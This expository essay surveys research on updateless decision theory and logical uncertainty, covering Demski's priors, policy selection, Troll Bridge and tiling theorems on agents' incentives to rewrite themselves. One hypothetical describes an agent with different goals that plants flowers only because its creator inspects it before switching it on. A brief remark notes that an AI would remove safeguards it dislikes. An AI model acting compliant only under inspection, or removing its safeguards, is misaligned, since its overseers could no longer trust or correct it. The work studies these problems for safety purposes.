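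One commenter asked why the agent should condition on "φ is provable" rather than on φ. Demski replied that an ignorant agent does not assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If it were built to update directly on φ, it would remove this feature when given the chance.

The agent makes decisions by searching for the program with the highest expected utility under P, as UDT 1.5 does with its weighted theories. Demski notes that this search is computable when the set of programs is finite, though not feasible in practice.

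### The paradox of ignorance

Demski thought his prior would also solve a puzzle of Christiano's, in which a more powerful reasoner seems to learn less than a weaker one. Christiano described the puzzle in a technical report on assigning probabilities to sentences of logic. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the main difficulty in Christiano's report is relaxing consistency requirements for reasoners with limited computing power without losing useful inferences.

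*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* describes the paradox using two agents that want to know whether every whole number has some property that can be checked case by case. The weak agent can't check the cases itself, so it asks its environment about small numbers, and each positive answer makes the general claim more likely. The strong agent can work out the small cases and already gives them a probability of 1, so it learns nothing from the same answers. It has to ask about larger numbers instead, which takes more resources.

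For example, suppose both agents give the general claim a probability of 1/10, and think that if the claim is false, each number has an independent 1/2 chance of having the property. Five positive answers multiply the weak agent's odds by 2⁵ = 32, from 1:9 to 32:9, and raise its probability to 78%. The strong agent knows the same five facts but stays at 10%.

The post argues that the strong agent may be right. If it knows some other reason why the small cases hold, they are weaker evidence for the general claim. Commenters replied that this reason may be only a separate calculation for each number. If several unrelated calculations all come out positive, the pattern needs explaining, and the general claim would explain it. Another comment attributed the problem to the strong agent's prior. An agent that starts with the weak agent's beliefs and conditions on the five cases assigns the general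 claim a probability of 78%. An agent that is certain of the cases but still assigns it 10% must have started with different beliefs about how the cases bear on the claim.

In Demski's construction, both agents would start from the ignorant prior and condition on "this case is provable". The update would be the same whether an agent found the proof itself or got it from another computer running the same logic, which is why he used the word "naturalistic". The strong agent's own calculations would then count as evidence for the general claim.

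He later withdrew part of this. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he pointed out that an agent making plans imagines its future self *possessing* a proof of φ, which is not the same as φ being provable. The prior allows for worlds in which the future self appears to have a proof but none exists. To conclude from an apparent proof that φ is provable, the agent would need a special link between its own theorem prover and its beliefs, and it would not automatically trust other theorem provers in the same way. But the answer to the paradox depended on treating its own prover and others equally, so it is incomplete without an account of how the agent recognises a proof in the world around it.

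### True proofs in a misleading order

Demski had conceded other limits from the outset. His prior is not uniformly coherent, and he had not shown that its probabilities converge as the agent finds more proofs. The agent also cannot lower its probability for φ after a long search finds no proof of φ, although it should. Demski sketched a version of the update with a limit on proof length to allow for this, but he did not construct a prior that satisfies it.

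Getting the agent's probabilities to settle down turned out to be a serious problem. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed that an adversary can push the agent's probabilities for many undecided sentences up or down as far as it likes, just by choosing which true theorems to prove to the agent and in what order.

The simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns agents that condition on theorems directly. Suppose the agent gives sentences x and y a probability of 1/2 each, independently, and y is a theorem. The adversary proves "x implies y". This rules out the case where x is true and y is false, which had a probability of 1/4. That leaves 1/4 for x and 1/2 for "not x", so the agent's probability for x falls to 1/3. A second theorem of the same kind, with a new y, lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to less than one in a thousand. Proving the ten y's themselves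 would return the probability to 1/2, so the adversary withholds those proofs.

Such a y always exists. If the prior gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 given x, it would give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. The program that computes the prior would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. To raise the probability of x, the adversary lowers the probability of "not x" in the same way.

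Real mathematicians reason in a similar way. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which states that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people who learn this come to doubt the axiom.

In Demski's version for GLS, the agent conditions on provability, and the conditions on x differ slightly, but the adversary can still make some probabilities swing back and forth forever. He was less worried about adversaries than about agents that mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches a further result suggesting that such manipulation is fairly easy, since the adversary does not need theorems that halve the odds each time.

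An updateless agent never revises its prior, but in an isolated problem its best policy is still to bet according to the conditioned probabilities. If these are wildly wrong, its policy will be bad.

By early 2018, Sam Eisenstat had found a prior that resists such an adversary. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes this prior, which draws random sentences much as Demski's does but checks them only for contradictions that involve "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the agent will learn the sentences. When the agent learns its nth theorem, it conditions on that sentence having been the nth draw. However many theorems it has seen, an undecided sentence φ could always be the next draw, so the probability of φ never falls below μ(φ) and, for the same reason, never rises above 1 − μ(not φ). The probabilities also converge, and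 their limits depend on which sentences the agent eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them.

These bounds are too low to help with most sentences. As a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* observed, the values of μ must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more. An agent that updates and faces Omega must give "the digit is one" a probability of at least about 1% to keep paying, and the prior can guarantee that for only about a hundred sentences. The agent also assumes that its next theorem will be a random draw, however one-sided the previous ones have been. In the post, Demski still regarded logical induction as "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

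### Learning pi by its pattern

An agent whose prior samples one sentence at a time has trouble recognising infinite patterns. One remedy is to sample programs that print lists of sentences, so that a single draw can add infinitely many. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a way to do this with Eisenstat's prior. But an agent that learns patterns too well will lose its uncertainty about pi, as a universal inductor does.

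Such an inductor comes to expect the digits of pi because it favours sequences that short programs can generate, roughly halving a sequence's weight for each additional bit of program. Suppose it has seen the binary digits of pi up to a position near the millionth. A program that follows pi until then but gives the wrong digit next must also specify the position, which takes about 20 bits unless the position has a simpler description. Its weight is therefore about 2²⁰ times lower than that of the program for pi, so the inductor gives the wrong digit a probability of around one in a million, which is far too low for the agent to pay Omega.

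Hiding theorems from the inductor does not stop it from predicting later digits of pi, since it can do so from the pattern in the earlier digits. Hiding the earlier digits would help, but the agent would have to find every appearance of pi in its data, in whatever form.

*Questioning GLS-Coherence* suggests asking less of the prior. Demski had assumed that an agent would approve of its future beliefs only if they matched its present conditional probabilities on each possible proof. This is more than its plans require. It is enough that for any sentence φ,

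P(φ | my later probability for φ is p) = p.

An agent that satisfies this condition would adopt its later self's estimate of φ if it knew that estimate. It does not have to predict how a given proof will change the estimate, which may depend on calculations it cannot yet carry out. In an isolated problem, it would let its later self decide.

Demski thought that a very crude prior might then be enough, with almost no structure apart from this trust in a much better reasoner. He did not construct such a prior. The early prices of a logical inductor are a natural candidate, since they are crude but come to reflect the expectation that later prices will be more accurate.

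## Can an agent choose its policy early and still use later theorems?

An agent that has a crude prior and trusts its later self must still decide what that later self should do. Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why this is harder with theorems than with coins. In the models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observation. It can choose a table that lists an action for every observation. Its later selves look up the action without having to think, so the early self understands everything they will do.

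An agent that learns mathematics becomes more powerful over time, and its early self could not hold a table covering everything its later self might believe. Even a table covering only ten probabilities, each rounded to a whole percentage, would have more than 10²⁰ rows. So the early self has to choose a program that will run on knowledge it does not yet have. Garrabrant called this *robust delegation* and compared it to a person directing an AI more capable than they are. He argued that the two selves will never disagree only if a single center of control governs both. The center has to be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self has to use its greater abilities to serve it.

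### Policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a fairly direct way to do this with a logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical sentences improve from stage to stage. The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems. On problem n, it does the following:

1. Run the inductor to an early stage m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. Demski suggests log n.
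2. Use the prices at stage m to estimate how well each of a set of candidate programs would do, and choose the best.
3. Run the inductor on to stage n.
4. Give the prices at stage n to the chosen program, and take the action it returns.

In symbols, the agent chooses

best(n) = the program p in Π(n) that maximises E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ],

and its action is

A(n) = best(n) applied to P_n.

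Here P_n is the list of prices at stage n, Π(n) is the set of candidate programs, and E_m is an expectation calculated from the prices at stage m. U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x, and policy(x) is the program it uses there.

The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because the number n may be so large that nobody has yet traded sentences about it at stage m. The agent at stage m therefore estimates how each program would do in a typical problem that shares that early stage. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, the agent at stage 20 chooses the program for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The program can use the actual value of n when it runs.

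Occasionally the agent ignores best(n) and uses a program chosen at random. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why it needs to. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and a trader with most of the money in the market makes bets implying that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent therefore takes the $5. The bets only count if the agent takes the $10, so the trader loses nothing and the same thing happens next time. An agent that sometimes *explores*, by taking an action it does not think best, will discover that $10 is worth more than $5.

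The set of candidate programs has to grow slowly. If the agent compares many programs using rough estimates, it has probably overrated the one with the highest estimate. Traders can correct this by betting against the programs near the top, but only if programs aren't added faster than traders can correct their estimates.

A candidate program could ignore P_n and do all the computation itself, but Demski expected that most of the useful programs would be short and would rely on the inductor for the difficult computation. One such program takes whichever action has the highest expected utility at stage n, as an ordinary updateful agent does. *Predictable Exploration*, an October 2017 forerunner of the proposal, similarly suggests that a policy could depend on a small number of key beliefs. That would keep the policy simple enough to assess at the early stage, though the post does not say how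 to pick the beliefs.

### Paying Omega and taking one box

In logical counterfactual mugging, policy selection pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), because a program that pays still has the higher expected value at that stage. By stage n the inductor may have a proof that the digit is zero, but the program doesn't use it. In a straight bet on the digit, policy selection would instead choose, at stage f(n), a program that looks up the digit's price at stage n and bets accordingly. Policy selection gets the same results as UDT 1.5, Slepnev's procedure that samples proofs from weighted theories, without needing a list of theories that contain false axioms.

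Policy selection also handles *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a variant of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed on a decision theory mailing list in 2010 and Slepnev posted on LessWrong a year later. One of two boxes always contains $1,000. The other, which is opaque, contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's calculation and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But even a fairly weak predictor can foresee that an agent that reasons this way will take both, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets only $1,000 as a result of using its extra computing power.

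Earlier work studied the problem with agents that search for proofs, where the predictor has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the agent cannot tell from its own axioms whether the predictor's are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking only the opaque box would earn it nothing, instead of proving that it would earn $1,000,000.

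With logical inductors, the agent and the predictor differ only in stage. The agent runs its inductor to stage n, and the predictor stops at an earlier stage g(n). An agent that acts on its latest prices will take both boxes, even if it explores. The predictor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the contents of the opaque box don't depend on what the agent does while exploring. The agent therefore learns that taking both boxes always earns an extra $1,000.

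If f(n) is much smaller than g(n), however, the predictor has time to work out which program the agent chose. When the agent compares programs at stage f(n), it does not yet know what is in the opaque box, and it expects the predictor to respond to its choice. It therefore chooses a program that takes only the opaque box.

The best program depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it thinks there is at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. Demski notes that the agent can then take only the opaque box with a probability just above 95% and take both boxes the rest of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of probability of taking both boxes costs the agent $10,000 and earns it only $10, so it should always take just the opaque box.

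*XOR blackmail* shows that an early choice does not always favour giving in to predictors. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of these is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because agents who receive it and pay turn out not to have suffered the disaster, even though paying does nothing to prevent it. Suppose the disaster costs $1,000,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, and the letter asks for $1,000. A policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $10,990, because the agent also receives the letter and pays in the 99% of cases where there is no disaster. An agent that chooses before any letter arrives can see this, and it chooses a program that refuses.

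In each of these cases, the agent chooses using ordinary conditional probabilities, as an EDT agent would, and doesn't need a special theory of what would have happened if it had acted differently. Demski saw this as an advantage. An agent that already knows how its problem will turn out has trouble making sense of the alternatives, but at an earlier stage it doesn't know, so they are still open. The drawback is that each stage gives a different picture of how outcomes depend on the agent's choice, and Demski did not think any one of them was the correct one.

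The information the designer gives the inductor at the start also matters. In one of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers, inspects its code, and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent has different goals and would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If the inductor's beliefs at stage f(n) leave open whether the creator switched the agent on, the program chosen at that stage plants flowers. If the inductor starts with axioms stating that the agent exists, the choice of program can't change its belief that the agent exists, so there is no reason to choose one that plants flowers.

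### Who gains from an early choice

Taking one box in Agent Simulates Predictor and paying Omega in counterfactual mugging both require the agent to follow an early plan, but Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes them by who benefits. An agent that takes one box is richer in the same situation where it has to choose, and Demski called such cases *all-upside*. He called counterfactual mugging *mixed-upside* because the agent that pays gets nothing back itself.

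One commenter objected that different possible selves gain in both cases. An agent that would take only the box even after seeing it empty makes a good predictor unlikely to leave it empty, but does not get rich if it does find the box empty. Demski agreed and described the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, the commitment replaces a bad outcome with a better one, whatever the probabilities. In a mixed-upside case, the commitment is a gamble, and its worth depends on the prior.

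This difference matters for logical uncertainty because it is so unclear which prior an agent should use. A thousand dollars is worse than a million under any prior, but whether paying Omega is a good policy depends on how much the agent has learned about the digit. Demski found it plausible that an agent should have separate mechanisms for the two kinds of case, with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and something weaker for the rest. His example of a theory that handles only all-upside problems was asymptotic decision theory, which judges each strategy by the inductor's best current estimate of what it will earn. An agent using this theory can do well on those problems, but it treats a computed digit as settled and refuses to pay Omega.

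### How early is early enough?

Policy selection works in the mixed-upside cases only if the agent chooses at a suitable stage, f(n). If it chooses too late, it already knows the digit and picks a program that refuses to pay. If it chooses too early, its prices are close to arbitrary, and so is its choice of program. Suppose n is a million and the inductor settles the digit at stage 500. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses at stage 1,000 and refuses to pay. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses at about stage 20, when it doesn't yet know the digit but may not know what Omega is offering either.

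Making f grow more slowly lets the agent pay on easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to start making sensible choices in general. Demski considered this a real trade-off, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to accept muggings over easier mathematics. He complained that policy selection gives no guidance on how far to slow f. He called it "a dirty trick", but one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew of.

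The difficulty is clearest when the agent can get partial evidence cheaply. Demski's example is a mugging over whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it is not. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. If the number turns out not to be prime, the agent's estimates might go as follows:

| What the agent has found out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of the policy of paying |
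|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 1/230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 2/230 | −$12 |
| It is not a multiple of 3 either | 3/230 | $32 |
| It fails a full test for primality | 0 | −$100 |

An agent refuses if it chooses its policy immediately, pays if it first does two trivial divisions, and refuses again if it finishes the test. None of these stopping points is obviously the right one. Demski wrote that there seems to be no clear line between too updateless and not updateless enough.

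A weak agent may also be unable to tell how hard a mathematical question is. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* described a version in which the agent searches for short proofs, Omega searches for medium-length proofs, and only a long proof can settle the coin. Omega rewards the agent if it proves that the agent would pay if the coin fell the losing way. The agent finds a short proof that paying is worth $10,000 in one case and −$100 in the other, and it pays. But it never works out what it would get by refusing. As far as it knows, Omega could find a proof that the coin did not fall the losing way. Since a falsehood implies everything, Omega could then prove that *any* agent would pay if the coin fell that way, and would reward them all. To rule this out, the agent would need to prove that no medium-length proof settles the coin, and it is too weak to do so.

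Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof. It could guess from experience, or from cryptographers' assumptions, that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter agreed that this might be right, and said that an agent could then spend a small, fixed time choosing a successor program and leave the rest to the successor, which is essentially policy selection. Demski answered that the inductor's beliefs after so little time might be terrible.

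Several people have suggested ways to choose when the agent should fix its policy. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the earliest prices would not be good enough to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer, in which stage f(f(n)) decides how to use stage f(n), which decides how to use stage n. Martín Soto, who had worked on a similar idea, replied that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much but leave the first decision to a stage with even less information. He argued that no general solution is possible, because the agent would have to know in advance which information to ignore, and it can find that out only by looking at the information.

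An agent could also decide early on how long to wait. Under UDT 2, a later version of the theory, the agent adjusts how long it thinks about policies as it goes along. Demski pointed out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that an agent using policy selection can do much the same by choosing a program that thinks further before settling on a strategy. But either approach works only if the agent's early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are, so that it does not rush into a bad policy. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at such short times.

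Diffractor's *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) comes closer to a principle. Before choosing a policy, the agent should learn everything that stays the same in the alternative case the predictor considers. Suppose a fair coin sets a first bit, and a second bit matches it with 75% probability. Omega pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. An agent that always pays averages 50 cents. If it may look at the first bit before choosing its policy, it does better to pay only when that bit is 1:

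First bit 1: ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1 = $1.25

First bit 0: $0, since paying would be worth ¼ × $2 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.25

This averages 62.5 cents. The calculation assumes that Omega leaves the first bit unchanged when it asks what the agent would have done if the second bit had been different. If Omega changes the first bit to match, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

The principle follows from the standard result that free information never lowers the value of the best choice, applied here to policies. Diffractor noted that the proof uses ordinary probability and does not quite cover logical induction. Applying the principle also requires the agent to know which facts Omega will hold fixed, which in the logical case depends on how Omega carries out its surgery. The principle seems right, but when the agent should choose its policy then depends mostly on the predictor.

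Before he proposed policy selection, Demski tried to avoid the problem of timing. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) describes *average decision theory*, in which the agent places its problem in an infinite sequence of similar ones and follows the strategy with the best average so far. In a sequence of muggings over consecutive digits, always paying earns $4,950 on average, while never paying earns nothing. The agent pays even if it knows every digit, because it in effect pretends not to know which problem it is in.

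The agent compares a finite list of strategies and switches only when another's average payoff exceeds its current strategy's by more than ε. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy's, provided that each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. The proof assumes a reliable way to calculate what the other strategies would have earned. A bigger weakness is that the agent's choice depends on which sequence of problems is used. If the sequence contains only the muggings in which the digit has the losing value, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses, although it faces exactly the same situation as before. The sequence has the same role as the prior in UDT and is just as arbitrary.

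### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on the *Troll Bridge* problem however slowly f grows. An agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that thinks crossing is a good idea can cross safely every time.

An agent that starts out pessimistic will never learn this, because it crosses only when exploring, and those crossings always end badly. A poor prior could explain that failure, but Demski argues, mainly from Sam Eisenstat's ideas, that even an agent that begins by crossing safely will eventually stop crossing. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0", and assume that n is large.

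1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor has a proof of X, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must be crossing either because it is exploring or because the program it judged best told it to cross.
3. The program cannot have told it to. Given the proof of X, stage f(n) values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so it would have chosen a program that stays.
4. The agent is therefore exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
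5. This shows that if the inductor has a proof of X, then X is true. The agent can follow the same reasoning, so it can prove this too.
6. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system of axioms proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. The agent therefore proves X, and from then on it stays off the bridge.

The bridge was safe as long as the agent was willing to cross it, and X can be proved only because the agent would act on such a proof. A slower f only delays the failure, because a single argument covers every large n, and f(n) will eventually reach a stage that has found this argument as long as it keeps growing. In the mugging, by contrast, the digits can get harder as n increases, so stage f(n) may never determine them.

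Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth really wanted to cross. Demski answered that if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it has a proof, that trader loses its money when the proof of X arrives. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) concluded that an agent with this kind of inductor probably ends up refusing to cross. For the standard kind, which only comes to believe proved statements over time, it found a different loophole, also based on Löb's theorem, that appears to allow the same failure. The case against policy selection here is strong but not fully proved.

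### Two agents that both want to choose first

Most of the problems so far involve an agent and a predictor that only responds to it. When other agents are also choosing policies, choosing early is less clearly an advantage. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an updateful driver who can see that policy will swerve. Two updateless drivers will each try to commit first. Each also wants to know how the other will respond, but working that out takes time, and the aim is to choose before learning anything. Demski described this as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

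He thought this had the same source as the trouble with logical uncertainty. People usually learn what to expect of one another from experience, real or imagined, and an agent that chooses its policy in ignorance has no such experience. Two such agents cannot even assume that they are ignorant in the same way, since neither knows the other's prior. Demski could only guess at the outcome of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. One program he considered cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. Two players using it would move towards full cooperation, but each would do a little better by cooperating slightly less than the other.

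Demski suggested that an agent might instead *learn* to be updateless. It would try to learn from experience on which problems it does better by planning early, rather than commit to a fixed prior. He gave no algorithm for this and did not know whether it would help agents cooperate.

### A policy the agent cannot reconsider

Policy selection was meant to prevent disagreement between the agent's early and later selves. To test this, Demski considered an agent that chooses one program for a whole series of decisions and consults a more advanced stage of the inductor at each step. He thought it likely that someone could prove a form of temporal consistency for this agent. If the program would gain by being replaced by another that runs about as fast, it can use the inductor to predict what the other program would do and do the same.

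This result would be weaker than it sounds, because the agent chooses its program at stage f(n) and never reconsiders it. The program may be able to recognize and adopt better policies, but nothing guarantees this, since the agent chose it when it knew little. Demski and colleagues have since sketched proofs of stability for several versions of UDT. In 2017, Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to rewrite itself, and he doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

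## Has any updateless agent been proved to want no change to itself?

Much of the appeal of updatelessness is the claim that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. For fifteen years after Wei Dai proposed UDT, nobody published a proof of this. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024), Demski wrote that he knew of no such theorem and that UDT's stability was "only a conjecture". Demski and colleagues sketched several proofs in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025).

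The goal was to prove *tiling*. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The definition depends on trust between two stages of an agent. The earlier stage trusts the later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later stage. Trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. The main motive for the work is AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system would rather remove it, but the theorems are pure decision theory.

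Earlier research on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor that uses the same axioms, such an agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that this is impossible if the axioms are consistent. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the new proofs use this.

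### Rewriting as one action among others

In the set-up, the agent has a list of available actions for each observation, and a policy assigns one action to every observation. Anything the agent remembers counts as part of what it observes. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in particular ways to other observations. For each of these, there is another action that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, an agent that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

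We can convert a self-modifying policy q into a policy with the same outward behavior that never rewrites itself. We replace each self-modifying action with its double, write the forced responses into the table, and repeat until no self-modifications are left. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(q). Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single answer, which rules out endless loops of self-modification and cases where the order of the changes matters. They also assume that self-modifications never fail.

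Logical counterfactual mugging provides a small example. Suppose the agent has two decisions. Early on, before it has computed the digit, it can leave its code alone or invisibly rewrite it, at no cost, so that it will pay when asked. Later, Omega asks for the money. With a probability of 1/2 for each value of the digit, the four policies are worth:

| Early action | Planned response when asked | Effective response | Value |
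|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |
| Leave the code alone | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Rewrite | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |
| Rewrite | Refuse | Pay | $4,950 |

The table takes for granted that Omega cares only about whether the agent pays, and not about whether it pays because of a rewrite. The general version of this assumption is **Policy Fairness**:

if eff(q₁) = eff(q₂), then E[ u | π = q₁ ] = E[ u | π = q₂ ].

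Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could punish agents that stay as they are. Policy Fairness excludes environments that reward Python over C++. It also seems to exclude the kind of Omega that Diffractor objected to, whose verdict on an agent depends on how well the agent's calculations of pi are hidden. Since E is the agent's own expectation, the assumption restricts what the agent believes as well as what the world is like. An agent that thinks it may well live in a world that favors Python violates the assumption, even if no such world exists.

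**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

For the proof, let q be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy eff(q) contains no self-modifications, so eff(eff(q)) = eff(q). The policies q and eff(q) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same value. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without self-modifications.

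The theorem allows ties. In the table, three policies tie for first place, and UDT 1.1 could choose the last one, in which the agent plans to refuse but also rewrites itself so that it won't. However, the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself to every alternative.

### Trusting a self one cannot predict

Demski and colleagues call their own theorem unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single optimisation, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. Repeating the optimisation at each decision gives the same result. The theorem therefore violates the *Vingean Principle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated in 2013. Under this principle, a tiling result should allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do and must rely on more abstract knowledge of how the trustee decides. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 outline of his research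 plans, Demski remarks that it is easy to trust someone whose every action one can foresee. For the same reason, he rules out tiling results based on *reflective oracles*, an earlier device that lets probabilistic agents reason about themselves. With such an oracle, a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own.

UDT 1.0 fits the principle better, since it chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about the rest. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, and then it wants to change. In the button problem, pressing green twice earns $10 and pressing red twice earns $5. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its other press will be red. It then values pressing red at $4.50 and pressing green at $1. If it were offered a third option, "press green now and rewrite yourself to press green next time", it would value that at $10 and take it.

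The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming **Policy Coordination**. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each response in that policy, judged on its own, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. The assumption fails in the button problem because two greens are better overall than two reds, but a single green looks worse than a single red.

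**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never ranks a self-modifying action above every action that leaves its code unchanged.

Suppose it did, at some observation o. Its actual policy would then include that self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the policy is equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's response at o must look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response involves no self-modification, which contradicts the supposition.

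This is a weak kind of self-trust. The agent trusts its other decisions because we assume it thinks they are good, and its decision procedure plays almost no part in the argument. Demski and colleagues describe the assumption as "bold and unjustifiable".

Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
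- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless double combined with the agent's giving the forced response of its own accord.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent looks for the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well from "the second response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was.
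- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response belonging to the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 formula, though it need not know what the formula will recommend.

We can follow the proof through the mugging, with UDT 1.0 deciding early on whether to rewrite itself to pay:

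1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewriting is worth as much as leaving the code alone and paying anyway, which is $4,950.
2. That cannot be more than the best pair of responses is worth.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, leaving the code alone and later giving whichever response belongs to the best pair is worth at least $4,950.
4. By Action Coordination, that response is the one UDT 1.0 will pick when it considers the later decision by itself.
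5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will pick in this way. So leaving the code alone, with nothing further specified, is worth at least $4,950, and rewriting is no better.

The early agent relies on knowing how its later self decides, as the Vingean Principle requires, and never has to work out that its later self will pay. This is an advance on the first two theorems, but it depends heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires the agent to hold probabilities about its own expectations. A known framework for such self-reference avoids contradiction, but no feasible computation can implement it.

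Limited Self-Modification is also severe. They think it can be relaxed a good deal but never dropped for agents that learn, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise without waiting forever to see all the consequences.

### When a commitment and a choice are different evidence

Before the paper appeared, a reader had in effect challenged Fine-Grained Fairness in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, arguing that UDT is probably not stable in general. An evidential updateless agent considers what its choice is correlated with, and its decision today may be correlated with different facts from its decision tomorrow.

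For example, suppose an agent and its twin can each pay $1 to give the other $3. The agent's later self will reason exactly as the twin does, so if it pays, the twin almost certainly pays too. The early self therefore expects to gain $2 if it leaves its code alone. But suppose the early self can rewrite its code to keep the dollar, the twin cannot do the same, and the decision to rewrite is not correlated with anything the twin does. The twin will still pay, so the early self expects to gain $3 by rewriting. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite would be worth $0, because if the later self *chose* to keep its dollar, the twin would too.

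Demski replied that tiling results always rest on assumptions and that he expected to need one of this sort, which requires an action to have the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. The reader agreed that this would block the counterexample but thought it a big assumption to make in practice. A person deciding how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people, whereas a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. The reader seems right that the assumption will often fail. Demski answered that UDT could still count as a success if it picks a sensible successor where the assumption fails.

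### The digit of pi again

In all of these theorems, every policy is judged by the same fixed probability distribution. The agent in Demski's 2016 argument instead switches from one set of expectations, E₀, to another, E₁, when it proves that the digit is zero. Demski and colleagues do not work through this case, but their set-up shows where the proof of Theorem 1 stops applying.

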